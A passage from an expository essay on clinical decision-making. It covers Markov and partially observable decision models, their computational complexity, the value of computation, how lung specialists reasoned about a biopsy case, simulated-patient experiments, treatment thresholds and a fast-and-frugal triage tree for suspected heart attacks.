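slow: 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 116

So in the second year the doctor should give the relief drug for severe disease and the slow drug for mild disease, and the two states are worth 54 and 116. Those numbers now go into the first year, when the disease is severe:

relief: 50 + 0.1 × 116 + 0.9 × 54 = 110.2

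slow: 30 + 0.5 × 116 + 0.5 × 54 = 115

The slow drug is the better first step, even though the relief drug looks better now, by 50 points to 30. The complete strategy is to start with the slow drug, continue it if the patient improves, and switch to the relief drug if not.

For a patient with severe disease, the slow drug lowers the patient's score by 20 points this year and raises the chance of mild disease next year by 40 percentage points, so it is worth giving if having mild rather than severe disease next year is worth more than 50 points. That difference is 40 points at the end of the second year but 62 a year earlier, because a patient with mild disease then has a good year ahead and a better chance of another. Simon's shortcut scores a step by its immediate benefit and the position it leaves, so a doctor who thinks one step ahead but values that position using the figure of 40 will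 choose the wrong drug.

The example assumes that a drug works equally well whether or not the patient has taken it before. Suppose instead that the slow drug loses strength, so that in a second year of use it keeps only 60% of mild patients mild. For a patient who improved on it, continuing is now worth 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 104 and the relief drug is worth 110, so the doctor should switch. The model can't represent this with two states, because the slow drug's effect on a mild patient now depends on whether the patient has already taken it.

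The usual fix is to include the patient's history in the state. Denton does this in his general model because treatments often have lasting effects. "Mild, has taken the slow drug" and "mild, has not taken the slow drug" become separate states, and the analyst can still use the same equation.

Denton's main example is the treatment of type 2 diabetes. The model divides results of the HbA1c test, which measures long-term blood sugar, into ten bands, and the doctor can add any of five classes of drug. There is a decision every three months from diagnosis, in the patient's mid-fifties, until age 100, or about 180 stages. With ten possible test results at each stage, a decision tree would have 10^180 paths even if the doctor never changed a drug. A Markov decision process records the current band and which of the five drugs the patient has started. Ten bands and 32 possible drug histories give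 at most 320 states, so there are fewer than 60,000 combinations of state and stage.

Denton estimated the transition probabilities from 30,249 pairs of tests taken about three months apart. Without drugs, for example, a woman in the band from 7.5 to 8% had a 33% chance of still being in it at the next test. If two patients are now in the same band and on the same drugs, the model gives them the same forecast, even if one patient's sugar has been rising for a year and the other's has been falling. Adding the previous test result to the state would separate them but multiply the number of states by ten.

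### More attributes

Each new attribute of the patient multiplies the number of states in the same way. Twenty attributes that are either present or absent, such as smoking or kidney disease, give 2^20 = 1,048,576 states. A full table of transition probabilities for a single action would have more than a trillion entries. Denton uses the usual name for this growth, the curse of dimensionality. A faster computer solves only part of the problem, because dividing patients more finely also leaves fewer of them from which to estimate how often each transition happens.

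To keep the calculation manageable, model builders merge states. *From mechanistic models to artificial intelligence*, a study of drug dosing for older cancer patients, describes each patient by three attributes with two values each: fit or frail, a good or bad recent test, and a full or reduced dose. This gives eight states. Intensive care produces far more data. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, on mechanical ventilation, starts from 44 clinical features, which would allow 17.6 trillion combinations even if each had only two values. A clustering program grouped similar patient records into 650 states. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* uses 750 clusters plus one state each for survival and death, and divides the doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure into five bands each.

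This is the first of Simon's two approaches, an exact solution to a simplified problem. Two patients in the same cluster get the same recommendation even if they differ in something the clustering ignored. If that difference also affects what happens to them next, the present state no longer contains all the information needed to predict the next one, and the Bellman equation gives the best strategy only for the simplified problem.

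Sometimes the disease makes the problem easier. If sicker patients are also more likely to get worse, and a few other conditions hold, the best strategy is to wait while severity is below a threshold and act at or above it. Denton cites proofs of this for models of liver disease, HIV and type 2 diabetes. A program has less to compute, and the doctor has only one number to remember.

### When the doctor cannot see the state

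So far the doctor has known which state the patient is in. In the biopsy case, nobody knew whether the fungus was present, because every test could be wrong. A model with hidden states is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The planner tracks a belief, which is a probability for each state the patient might be in, and revises it after every action and result. For example, a negative bronchoscopic biopsy lowered the probability of fungus from 20% to 6.7%.

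According to *Belief-State Engine* (2026), the belief is all the planner needs from the patient's history to choose optimally. The hidden-state problem therefore becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with beliefs as its states. This formulation also accounts for the value of tests, since a test that does not improve the patient's health may still change the belief enough to change the treatment.

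There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but a program can make the number finite by rounding each probability. Rounding to the nearest 5% leaves 21 different beliefs with two hidden states, 10,626 with five and about 10 million with ten.

Exact methods avoid rounding by keeping a list of strategies for the remaining stages, with the value of each strategy in every hidden state. For any belief, the program averages each strategy's values, weighted by that belief, and picks the strategy with the highest average. But with three actions and three results per stage, the list grows from 3 to 81 to 1,594,323 strategies, as in the first table. The program can delete any strategy that isn't the best for any belief, and this often removes most of them. Even so, Denton writes that the more efficient exact methods are generally limited to small problems.

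Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) gave a theoretical reason to expect this in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, which compares problems where the planner can see the state with problems where the state is hidden. When the state is visible, a computer can find the best strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. That size includes the number of states, so the curse of dimensionality remains. When the state is hidden and the number of stages is fixed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis considered a fast solution even less likely than for NP-complete problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

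Research has shown that most likely no program could carry out the best strategy efficiently at the bedside, even after unlimited computing beforehand.

Two obvious compromises are also hard to compute. A planner might accept a strategy that is only guaranteed to be close to the best, but *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* finds that fast methods are unlikely to offer such a guarantee for several versions of the problem. The planner might instead look for the best strategy that is short enough to write down, as a clinical guideline has to be. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places that problem in a somewhat lower complexity class, but nobody expects a fast general method for it either.

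These results are only "most likely" true because they rest on unproved beliefs about what computers can do quickly. The best known is that P differs from NP, or roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. The theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) confirms that this was still open in December 2026. Many researchers had relied on a stronger belief, the exponential-time hypothesis, until OpenAI published a proof in October 2026 that it is false, as *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports. The new algorithm in that proof is still far slower than polynomial time, so it does not make hidden-state planning easy.

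These results also concern the hardest cases. Fortnow points out that P could differ from NP while programs still work well on the problems people care about, and *Belief-State Engine* reports that approximate methods for hidden states now handle problems of useful size. But these methods have weaknesses. QMDP, for example, is fast but assumes that the planner will know the true state after the next step. In the biopsy case, a program using QMDP would have no reason to order the biopsy, because it would assume that the presence or absence of a fungus would be known tomorrow even without the test.

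All these methods also need to be given the probabilities or a working simulation of the disease. *OICycle* (2026) notes that real clinical data rarely contain enough information to derive either, and proposes a way to learn from patient records without them.

### Discarding strategies in bulk

A program can also save work by rejecting whole groups of strategies at once. *Decision-theoretic Refinement Planning in Medical Decision Making* (Haddawy, Doan and Kahn, 1996) applied this method to deep-vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg. A clot in the thigh can travel to the lungs and kill the patient, but the drugs that prevent this can cause serious bleeding. Doctors at the time had two harmless tests, an ultrasound scan and a cheaper electrical measurement of blood flow. They could also use venography, an X-ray with injected dye that occasionally caused a clot, or wait a week and test again.

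An earlier study had compared 24 strategies that its authors considered clinically interesting. Haddawy and colleagues allowed up to four tests in a row and found 6,206 possible strategies for the same problem. That number is far smaller than in the artificial case at the start, partly because they assumed testing stops once the doctor decides to treat.

Their program first treats similar actions as one. For example, it combines the two harmless tests into a single test that costs between $120 and $300 and correctly clears between 90 and 98% of patients who have no clot. Any strategy that uses this combined test has a range of possible values. If the top of that range is below the bottom of another strategy's range, the program can discard every specific version of the first strategy without evaluating each one. Otherwise, it splits the group into more specific strategies and compares again.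 Because the program discards only strategies it can prove are inferior, it is guaranteed to find the best ones if it runs to the end.

The program discarded 5,150 strategies, or 83%, without examining them individually. It found five strategies for which no alternative was better on both deaths and cost. The cheapest was to neither test nor treat anyone, which cost $1,905 per patient and led to 15.9 deaths per 1,000. A strategy that used the electrical test, confirmed positive results by venography and treated only thigh clots cost $2,359 and reduced deaths to 5.5. The most effective strategy was an ultrasound scan, followed by venography if the scan was negative. It cost $3,276 and led to 4.5 deaths.

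Two of the strategies the earlier study recommended were not among the five. Haddawy and colleagues attribute the longer list of good strategies to the wider search, and conclude that it may be better to let a program sift thousands of strategies than to have experts pick a few. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement may come from the disease model, because they also found that the earlier study had modelled calf clots differently, as if these led straight to the lungs.

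The number of possible strategies grew from 158 with at most one test to 37,310 with up to five. On the largest version, a standard decision-tree program took 1.96 seconds per strategy, or about 20 hours in total. The researchers' program, which used grouped actions, took 0.21 seconds per strategy, or a little over two hours. This advantage depends on a person grouping the actions well, and the researchers considered their speed comparison suggestive, not conclusive.

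### When to stop computing

A two-hour calculation is fine for writing a guideline, but in an emergency the patient may get worse while the computer works. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) considers a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure. If she has respiratory failure and nobody puts her on a ventilator, her heart may stop. If she goes on a ventilator needlessly, weaning her off it may take a long time, during which she has a high risk of fatal pneumonia.

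The right choice depends on whether the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold. Horvitz and colleagues used a network of 37 linked medical variables to find that probability. Exact calculation in such networks is another problem with no known fast general method, so their program set upper and lower limits on the probability and narrowed them in steps. In a typical run on a computer of the time, the gap between the limits halved about every 36 seconds. One way of dividing the full calculation produced 144 parts that took about 12 seconds each, or 29 minutes in total.

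The doctor does not need to wait that long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she should use the ventilator if the probability of failure is above 30%, and that after 72 seconds the program has narrowed that probability to between 40% and 65%. She should use the ventilator at any value in that range, so further computing can only delay the decision.

Horvitz and colleagues turned this into a general rule. The expected value of computation is

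(expected utility of the best decision after computing for longer, allowing for the delay) − (expected utility of the best decision now)

The program should keep computing while the expected benefit of some amount of extra time exceeds the harm of delay, and otherwise act. If the limits were 20 and 45%, more computing might reverse the decision, and the program would have to compare that chance with the harm of leaving a woman with failing lungs untreated for another half minute. In the trials, the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation was complete. These were sample runs with a single finding at a time. A modern computer would finish this network much faster, but with a larger network or a shorter deadline, the program would again have to choose between computing further and acting.

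The idea is older than Simon's article. In 1952 the British mathematician I. J. Good distinguished rationality that ignores the time and effort of reasoning from rationality that takes them into account. Simon objected that taking them into account adds to the work, and Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged that calculating the value of computation in real time can take significant effort. They therefore did much of that work in advance by measuring how fast the limits converge on typical problems. In an emergency, the program then needs only the current limits, the rate of convergence, the utilities and the harm from delay. Horvitz and colleagues also suggested that a computer could collect more of these measurements when idle.

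## How clinicians decide without the calculation

Kuipers and colleagues solved the biopsy tree mainly to compare the solution with how doctors think. They gave the same case to three expert lung specialists and recorded what each said while deciding. Each specialist first thought aloud without interruption. An interviewer then asked questions, much as in an oral examination, to find out what the specialist knew but had not mentioned. Simon had co-written a 1984 book on this method, and Kuipers and colleagues thank him for his comments on their study.

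### One question at a time

All three specialists took the same steps in the same order. They first chose to do a biopsy rather than continue the current treatment, then chose the bronchoscopic kind, and last went over the infections the patient might have. Someone working from a decision tree would compare both kinds of biopsy, under every possible diagnosis, before deciding to do either.

The specialists differed a good deal within this sequence. One imagined being back at the day of admission and considered whether to do a biopsy then. Another added a sputum culture before the biopsy and a lung wash during it. The third considered drawing fluid from around the heart, then returned to the lung.

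None of the specialists mentioned giving amphotericin immediately until the interviewer asked about it. They then considered it obviously inappropriate unless the patient was too sick for any biopsy. Kuipers and colleagues suspect that the specialists were following a rule of testing before treating when a patient probably has a disease, the treatment is risky, and the patient can tolerate a definitive test. One specialist stated nearly this rule when questioned. The rule is sensible when the test is definitive, but it doesn't account for infections the test misses and barely accounts for patients who die from the test.

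The transcript of the third specialist also gives a small example of a doctor keeping to a decision already made. After choosing bronchoscopy, the doctor said there was little need to consider protozoa because the patient was "basically not immunosuppressed". The doctor then looked again at the white cell count, found it very low and admitted that the patient was, in a sense, suppressed. The doctor quickly went through the possible infections and kept the same plan.

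*Dealing with uncertainty, risks, and tradeoffs in clinical decisions* (1988), a companion article in a medical journal, describes the specialists' problem solving as effective and efficient. It criticizes them for using little information to choose between options and for dismissing immediate treatment, which might have worked just as well.

### Words instead of probabilities

Kuipers and colleagues also collected every phrase the specialists used to refer to how likely something was. In 39 phrases, they put a likelihood into a loose category, such as "very high" or "small". In 38, they compared it with another likelihood, for example by calling one procedure safer than another. Only 16 phrases contained a number, and 12 of those came from the same doctor.

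The specialists used these numbers to give a rough range ("maybe a 70 - 80% chance") or a threshold, and nobody added, multiplied or averaged them. In one exchange, a specialist imagined that the patient bled easily. The specialist said a biopsy would then have a 10 to 15% chance of killing him, and amphotericin probably a bit less, so amphotericin was the better choice. A decision tree would also have needed the chance that he had a fungal infection and how much the drug would help if he did.

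Comparisons of this kind work well when all the reasons favour the same option. Bronchoscopy avoids both general anaesthesia and opening the chest, so a doctor can conclude that it is safer than open biopsy without knowing by how much. But it also misses more infections. To weigh the extra safety against the extra misses, the doctor needs to know the size of each, which these comparisons don't provide. Doctors can avoid the weighing by basing the decision on a single consideration, as the specialists did. They chose bronchoscopy because it was less invasive, although one of them called the choice "somewhat of a toss-up".

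### What this saves and what it costs

Kuipers and colleagues attribute the piecemeal approach to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while using it. The biopsy tree has a dozen inputs, and whoever solves it must also keep track of several intermediate results. If a nurse interrupts halfway through, much of that work may be lost. A doctor who has decided on a biopsy but not yet on which kind has only that decision to remember, and can return to the problem later.

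The drawback is that a fact may come up only after the choice it should have influenced. Starting with whether to test or wait did no harm, because waiting is by far the worst option on any reasonable inputs. The problem arose over whether to test or treat, a question the specialists never asked aloud.

Missed infections are the clearest case. Even when a bronchoscopic biopsy obtains tissue, it misses 28.5% of fungal infections. If 20% of such patients have a fungus and the doctor trusts a negative result, these misses lower average survival by 2.5 points (0.20 × 0.285 × 44), more than the 1.6 points gained by sparing the other patients the drug. The specialists knew that bronchoscopy could miss a fungus, but they considered this only when comparing it with open biopsy. By then they had already passed over immediate treatment, the only option that cannot miss an infection. They also considered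 the risk of dying from a biopsy only at that stage, when just the difference between the two procedures mattered.

With the published inputs, their choice leads to 13 more deaths per 1,000 patients than open biopsy. If the chance of a fungus is 35% instead of 20%, their choice leads to 31 more deaths per 1,000 than immediate treatment.

The actual loss is probably smaller than these figures, because two of the specialists planned an open biopsy as a fallback. The published tree leaves out the option of an open biopsy after a negative bronchoscopy. If every negative bronchoscopy were followed by one, the loss would disappear at a 20% chance of fungus and fall to about 2 deaths per 1,000 at 35%.

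The two specialists actually intended to go on to open biopsy if the patient got worse, and one of them would accept a negative result if he improved. This spares some patients an operation they don't need, but those with a fungus get the drug later, when it may do less good. Nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. A doctor who can reconsider after each result does not need to get everything right at the start, but much depends on how clear the later information is and whether it comes in time.

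### Treating as a way of finding out

Several researchers have studied this with simulated patients. In the forerunner of these studies, *Decision Strategies in Simulated Environments* (1981), Kleinmuntz and Kleinmuntz invented diseases, symptoms, laboratory tests and treatments, and had three computer programs try to cure the simulated patients. One program maximised expected utility and updated its probabilities after every finding. Another used informal rules to search for a satisfactory solution, as Simon's theory suggests people do. The third acted at random. They found a trade-off between the quality of the decisions and the complexity of the rules.

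In 1985 Don Kleinmuntz took the idea further in *Cognitive Heuristics and Feedback in a Dynamic Decision Environment*. He programmed strategies based on heuristics psychologists had found in people, and again used a statistical optimum as the upper benchmark and random trial and error as the lower one. He then varied the task to see when the heuristics did well. Earlier research had concentrated on how common each disease is and how strongly a symptom points to it. These mattered less than the features involving feedback, meaning what the decision maker learns from the patient's response to treatment.

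This makes sense if a doctor can correct mistakes. A doctor who misjudges a diagnosis, gives a harmless drug and sees no improvement can try another drug tomorrow, so a careless first judgement delays treatment by a day. In the biopsy case, the same carelessness could kill the patient.

Feedback also lets clinicians treat with hardly any diagnosis, by giving one treatment, seeing whether it works, and trying the next if it doesn't. Kleinmuntz and Thomas (1987), in *The value of action and inference in dynamic decision making*, asked people to cure simulated patients with an unknown disease, either in this way or by working out the disease first. They varied how risky the treatments were, since harm from a wrong first treatment leaves less room for a second. They also gave some participants an aid that made the response to treatment easier to interpret. Both changes affected how well people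 did, but most people did not use the treat-and-watch strategy, even when it would have given better results.

Kerstholt (1994), in *Learning effects on strategy selection in a dynamic task environment*, tested whether people just needed more practice. Forty students at the University of Utrecht each looked after a simulated runner whose fitness, shown as a line on a screen, sometimes began to fall. Half of the falls were false alarms that would correct themselves. The others had one of three causes, each with its own cure: a drink, cooling or rest. Students could pay half a guilder to ask about a symptom or one guilder to try a cure. A successful cure earned 2.50 guilders, and a collapse cost 5.

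At these prices, even a perfect diagnosis loses half a guilder, because asking about all four symptoms costs 2 guilders and the cure costs 1 more. Giving the runner a drink without asking anything costs 1 guilder and works in three out of five real problems. Kerstholt simulated both strategies 5,000 times on a computer under each of six conditions, and treating without asking earned more in all six. Waiting to act until fitness had fallen halfway also increased earnings.

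Half the students received 15 minutes of practice, and the other half received 30 minutes with a running total of their money. This made no difference to their strategy. In each group of 20, seven students only tried cures. Seven in the group with less practice and nine in the other always asked about symptoms first, while the rest did some of each. All the students started with 100 guilders, and those with more practice finished with 97, compared with 84 for the others, because they asked better questions and worked faster.

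The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students who asked first, because Kerstholt's diagnosing program bought information about all four symptoms every time. A student who bought only the most useful piece would have wasted less money. *The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks* (Kerstholt, 1996) reports a later experiment in which prices did influence people. They tended to ask first when information was cheap and to act first when it was expensive, but they still asked in some conditions where acting would have paid better.

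Feedback helps only people who interpret it correctly. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 experiments, published between 1978 and 1997, in which people had to control a changing system, such as a simulated factory or forest fire. Delays between an action and its effect worsened performance in nearly all the studies that tested them. People tended to forget about corrections that had not yet taken effect, so they corrected again and overshot. A doctor who raises a dose before the last increase has taken full effect makes the same mistake. People also did badly when small errors compounded.

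### Sixteen doctors at work

*Clinical Reasoning in the Real World Is Mediated by Bounded Rationality* (Ferreira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2010) followed 16 physicians at a hospital in Brazil. The researchers recorded 20 appointments with patients and 16 discussions between specialists, and interviewed ten of the physicians. After the first four transcripts, they kept only complex cases, because in routine ones the doctor's first idea never changed.

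The doctors began with a standard set of questions that varied little within a specialty. They asked these until a sign or group of signs suggested a diagnosis, as pain in the lower right abdomen with fever suggests appendicitis. They then looked for evidence to confirm it. Only patients or colleagues pointed out evidence that contradicted the diagnosis. The doctors first tried to explain the contradiction away, and considered other diagnoses only if that failed. One heart surgeon disregarded a patient's complaint of leg cramps because it did not fit the diagnosis.

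Ferreira and colleagues use the term "saturation point" for the moment when a doctor considers a case resolved or postpones it. It works much like Simon's aspiration level. Doctors needed more evidence to reach it if a respected colleague had referred the patient, or if there had been many contradictions, even when they had dealt with them all. If doubts remained, they often postponed the decision to wait for another test, another opinion or a change in the patient. Ferreira and colleagues interpret this behaviour as bounded rationality, and several doctors said their habits saved effort. One paediatrician said that if doctors thought about alternative diagnoses all day, they "would not be able to finish our clinic".

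That remark is about a shortage of time, though, which is a different limit from a shortage of memory. A doctor with an empty waiting room might consider more alternatives. The study was not designed to tell these limits apart. Its participants recommended one another, an observer was in the room, and the researchers did not check whether the patients did well. The study is still good evidence that experienced doctors stop searching for a diagnosis once they find one that seems good enough, and it shows that colleagues can make them search longer.

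### How far ahead people look

Psychologists have measured planning more precisely in games where every move has a known value. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had people move between six boxes by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost a fixed amount, and the goal was the highest total over two to eight moves. The number of possible sequences grows from 8 with three moves to 256 with eight.

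Players chose the best sequence less often as the number of moves increased. They also tended to stop thinking about a sequence as soon as it contained a large loss, even though the largest win, 140 points, came right after it. For one group the loss was also 140, so they lost nothing by ignoring what came after. Two other groups faced a loss of only 100 or 70 and still avoided it, although this meant giving up a profit. Players could accept the loss when it came early and only a few moves remained, but they avoided the same moves when these came deeper in a longer sequence.

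*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) found the same habit in another 61 people. The habit did not depend on whether they were depressed, although the earlier experiment had given some reason to expect that it would.

A similar reflex might explain the lung specialists' choice. Immediate amphotericin starts with a toxic drug and open biopsy with an operation, while bronchoscopy does very little harm at first and the damage from missed infections comes later. A doctor who rejects any plan that begins badly will therefore choose bronchoscopy. But nobody has tested this on doctors, and the transcripts do not show the specialists starting to consider immediate treatment and then abandoning it.

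Other experiments suggest that people adjust how far they plan. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, players touched disks scrolling down a screen, where each choice limited the next. Players who looked further ahead revised their plans less often, and everyone could look further when the task was easier. In *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, people had 15 turns to reach one or two goals, and chance decided what each turn offered. Most of them used simple rules at first and planned ahead only towards the end. Planning was less useful early on because later events were likely to disrupt the plans.

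People who are new to a game rely on quick, shallow simulation and look further ahead as they become expert, according to the research summarised in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026). *Approximate planning in spatial search* cites chess and a version of four-in-a-row as examples. Older people looked less far ahead than younger people in the task used in *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making*. Medical experience may not work like chess experience, because a chess player soon discovers that a move was bad, while a doctor whose patient dies after a negative biopsy may never learn that the test was wrong.

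The biopsy case doesn't involve many steps, either. It takes only three events to miss an infection: the doctor does the biopsy, the result is negative and the patient goes untreated. People in the six-box experiment often planned three moves correctly, but they knew exactly what each move would do. Almost every step in the biopsy tree has several possible results, each with its own probability. If limited capacity did mislead the specialists, the cause is more likely to be the number of things they had to weigh at once than the number of steps.

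### Limited capacity or different aims

A study of three specialists and one case is weak evidence for a theory of how doctors think. Even if only 40% of lung specialists reasoned this way, three picked at random would all do so about 6% of the time. The order of the specialists' questions is also partly a matter of logic, as Kuipers and colleagues point out, since a doctor has to consider whether to do a biopsy before choosing which type.

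Another possible explanation, besides limited capacity, is that doctors care about more than the patient's chance of survival. Kuipers and colleagues consider the old principle of doing no harm, which might lead a doctor to consider a death caused by treatment worse than a death from disease. The published inputs allow a rough test of this idea. The table assumes a 20% chance of fungus and counts deaths from biopsies and from amphotericin given to patients who did not need it.

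| Strategy | Expected survival | Deaths caused by doctors, per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open biopsy | 55.5% | 15 |
| Amphotericin now | 55.2% | 16 |
| Bronchoscopic biopsy | 54.2% | 3 |
| No change | 48.0% | 0 |

A doctor who considers a death caused by treatment slightly more than twice as bad as a death from the infection should choose bronchoscopy, as the specialists did. If the chance of fungus is 35%, the death caused by treatment has to be about four times as bad. Many doctors and patients might accept a weight of two, so we cannot infer from the choice alone whether the specialists failed to maximise survival or had a different goal.

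Kuipers and colleagues found no sign in the transcripts of subtle considerations that a decision tree could not express. A dislike of causing harm would also not explain why none of the specialists mentioned missed infections when deciding whether to test or treat. But people can't always put what they know into words. Hsiao and Richardson describe experiments in which practice improved people's control of a system but not their answers to questions about it, although both improved together in a study with longer practice. The specialists' silence about missed infections is therefore only moderate evidence that they ignored them.

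The specialists probably hadn't simply forgotten about immediate treatment, because they still rejected it after the interviewer mentioned it. They seem to have had a firm policy against it. Limited cognitive capacity might still explain why they didn't check whether the policy suited this patient.

Doctors also have to justify what they do. "He might have had a fungus, so we looked before giving a dangerous drug" is an explanation that a patient, a colleague or a court can follow. An explanation based on weighted averages is harder to give and to defend, and Kuipers and colleagues accept that doctors may prefer the simpler method for this reason. They reply that this reason is partly related to limited capacity, because constructing an explanation takes mental work and the listener has to be able to follow it.

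The reply is partly fair, but it changes the claim. If the limit is the listener's capacity, a doctor who could solve the decision tree instantly would still choose bronchoscopy. The reply also does not address the principle of doing no harm, which is a view about what matters and would still hold with unlimited computing power.

None of the three explanations easily accounts for the behavior of the students who treated the simulated runner. Trying cures took less thought than diagnosis and earned more money, no real person could come to harm, and the students did not have to justify themselves to anyone. Many still asked about symptoms first. Kerstholt, building on Kleinmuntz and Thomas, suggests that anything resembling a diagnosis brings out a general habit of finding the cause before acting. Kuipers and colleagues likewise think that doctors may store past experience as rules. Such a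 habit saves thought, so it is compatible with bounded rationality. But if researchers count every habit as a sign of limited capacity, including habits that take more effort than the alternative, no result could count against the theory.

Better experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could occupy doctors' memory while they decide, as Worthy, Otto and Maddox (2012) did by giving participants a second task during a series of choices. If memory limits doctors, a second task should make them consider even fewer options, and a written list of options and probabilities should make them consider more. Doctors who reject immediate treatment because they refuse to cause harm should keep their choice even with the list, but change it if the researchers move some of the deaths from the drug to the disease while keeping the total the same. To test whether the need for a good explanation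 affects doctors' choices, researchers could tell only half of them that they will have to defend their decision.

Kuipers and colleagues' account also makes its own prediction about what would happen if researchers told doctors that both kinds of biopsy miss many more infections than they really do. Doctors who weigh whole plans against each other should switch to immediate treatment, while those who decide to test before they think about the test's errors should still choose a biopsy.

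## When a simple rule does as well as the calculation

The lung specialists in the biopsy case seem to have followed a rule of testing before treating. Such a rule saves a doctor a lot of work, but it may be wrong for a particular patient. The safest kind of rule is one based on a calculation that somebody has already done.

### The threshold probability

Suppose a doctor can treat or not treat, and has no more tests to order. Treatment gives a patient with the disease some benefit, B, and does a patient without it some harm, H, both measured in utility. If the probability of disease is p, treating has the higher expected utility when

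p × B > (1 − p) × H

and the two sides are equal at

p = H ÷ (H + B)

This value is the threshold probability, and the doctor should treat only if the probability of disease is above it. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who later co-wrote the biopsy study, published the idea in 1975.

In the biopsy case, a simple threshold gives the same answers as folding back, with less work. Amphotericin raises survival from 0 to 44% if there is a fungus and lowers it from 60 to 58% if there is not. Without the biopsy options, the threshold for giving it is therefore a 2 ÷ (2 + 44), or about 4%, chance of fungus. The estimates of 20 to 35% are so far above this that they don't need refining. The same threshold applies after a biopsy. The drug is still warranted after a negative bronchoscopic biopsy, which leaves a 6.7% chance of fungus, but not after a negative open biopsy, which leaves about 1%.

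The formula covers only those two options, though. At a 5% chance of fungus, a doctor who follows it will give amphotericin at once, even though starting with a bronchoscopic biopsy would raise survival by 1.1 points.

### Whether doctors use thresholds

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) surveyed 41 people online, 39 of them practising physicians, about six imaginary patients. Three might have a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and three might relapse with acute myeloid leukemia. The researchers varied the ratio of benefit to harm. They also told participants that treatment was justified above a certain probability, and gave that probability for the first case of each disease.

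Participants chose treatment more often as the ratio became more favourable. For embolism, where the chance of disease was always 50%, 16 of the 41 would treat at the least favourable ratio, 40 at the middle one and all 41 at the most favourable. For leukemia, the numbers were 8, 27 and 36. But the published counts imply that expected utility favoured treatment in all six cases, so everyone who chose not to treat departed from it.

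The researchers then compared three versions of the threshold. The expected-utility version takes benefit and harm from the medical literature. The regret version uses the same formula with each doctor's own ratings of how much they would regret failing to help a sick patient or needlessly treating a healthy one. The "dual-processing" version mixes the two, on the theory that people combine quick intuition with slow analysis. Of the 246 decisions, the expected-utility version matched 168, the regret version 187 and the dual-processing version 208.

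This is fair evidence that doctors weigh benefit against harm, but weak evidence about how they do it. A doctor who disbelieved the published figures and maximised expected utility using his own estimates could give the same answers as one who was avoiding regret.

Calculated treatment thresholds can differ widely from the ones doctors use. In suspected tuberculosis, according to *Rational decision making in medicine*, treatment does about 36 times as much good to a patient with the disease as harm to one without it. The calculation therefore favors treatment once the probability of disease exceeds 1 ÷ 37, or 2.7%, but in practice doctors wait until it is between 20 and 60%. Djulbegovic and Elqayam (2017) partly defend the doctors in *Many faces of rationality*, arguing that insisting on expected utility can be irrational in practice because most of the people treated at such a low threshold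 do not have the disease.

That objection is about the inputs. If needless treatment wastes money or makes people ill, those harms belong in H. A threshold of 20% would be correct if the benefit were 4 times the harm instead of 36.

Djulbegovic and Elqayam argue more broadly that no single standard of rationality suits every decision. They would use expected utility for policy, where analysts have computing power and no particular patient in front of them, and allow other standards at the bedside, including simple rules and the avoidance of regret. Their example is a US recommendation, based on decision analysis, to screen people for bowel cancer from age 50 to 75. A doctor might sensibly offer a colonoscopy to a very fit patient over 75. But the probabilities of the outcomes are also different for a fit 78-year-old than for an average one, and an expected-utility calculation using that patient's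 probabilities might well favour the colonoscopy too.

The standards conflict only if they give different answers when applied to the same facts about the same patient. This can happen when a doctor withholds a drug because harming a patient would feel worse than failing to help one. Someone then has to decide whether the doctor's regret should count. If doctors may pick a standard case by case, almost any choice will be rational by one of them. Djulbegovic and Elqayam accept that research still has to establish which standard fits which situation.

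### Trees that ask one question at a time

A doctor using a threshold still has to estimate a probability, but a fast-and-frugal tree doesn't require one. The tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question ends the search. Despite its name, it has little in common with a decision tree, because it contains no utilities and nothing to fold back.

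The best-known medical example comes from a rural hospital in Michigan. In *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training*, Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2009) report that doctors there sent about 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit, but only a quarter of those sent had a heart attack. Researchers gave the doctors a chart based on logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The doctors had to check seven symptoms and look up one of some 50 probabilities, and many disliked the chart.

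Green and Mehr then built a tree with three questions. Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017), in *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, give the number of patients at each step, out of 89:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a raised ST segment, a change that can indicate a heart attack? The 33 patients with this change go to the coronary care unit. Thirteen of them had a heart attack.
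2. Is chest pain the main complaint? Of the other 56 patients, the 29 for whom it is not go to an ordinary bed. None had a heart attack.
3. Is any of several other warning signs present? Of the last 27, the 17 with such a sign go to the unit, and two of them had a heart attack. The other 10 go to an ordinary bed, and none had one.

The tree therefore sent all 15 patients with heart attacks to the unit, along with 35 of the 74 without. Wegwarth and colleagues report that the doctors' judgement was at first no better than chance, the chart did better, and the tree did best.

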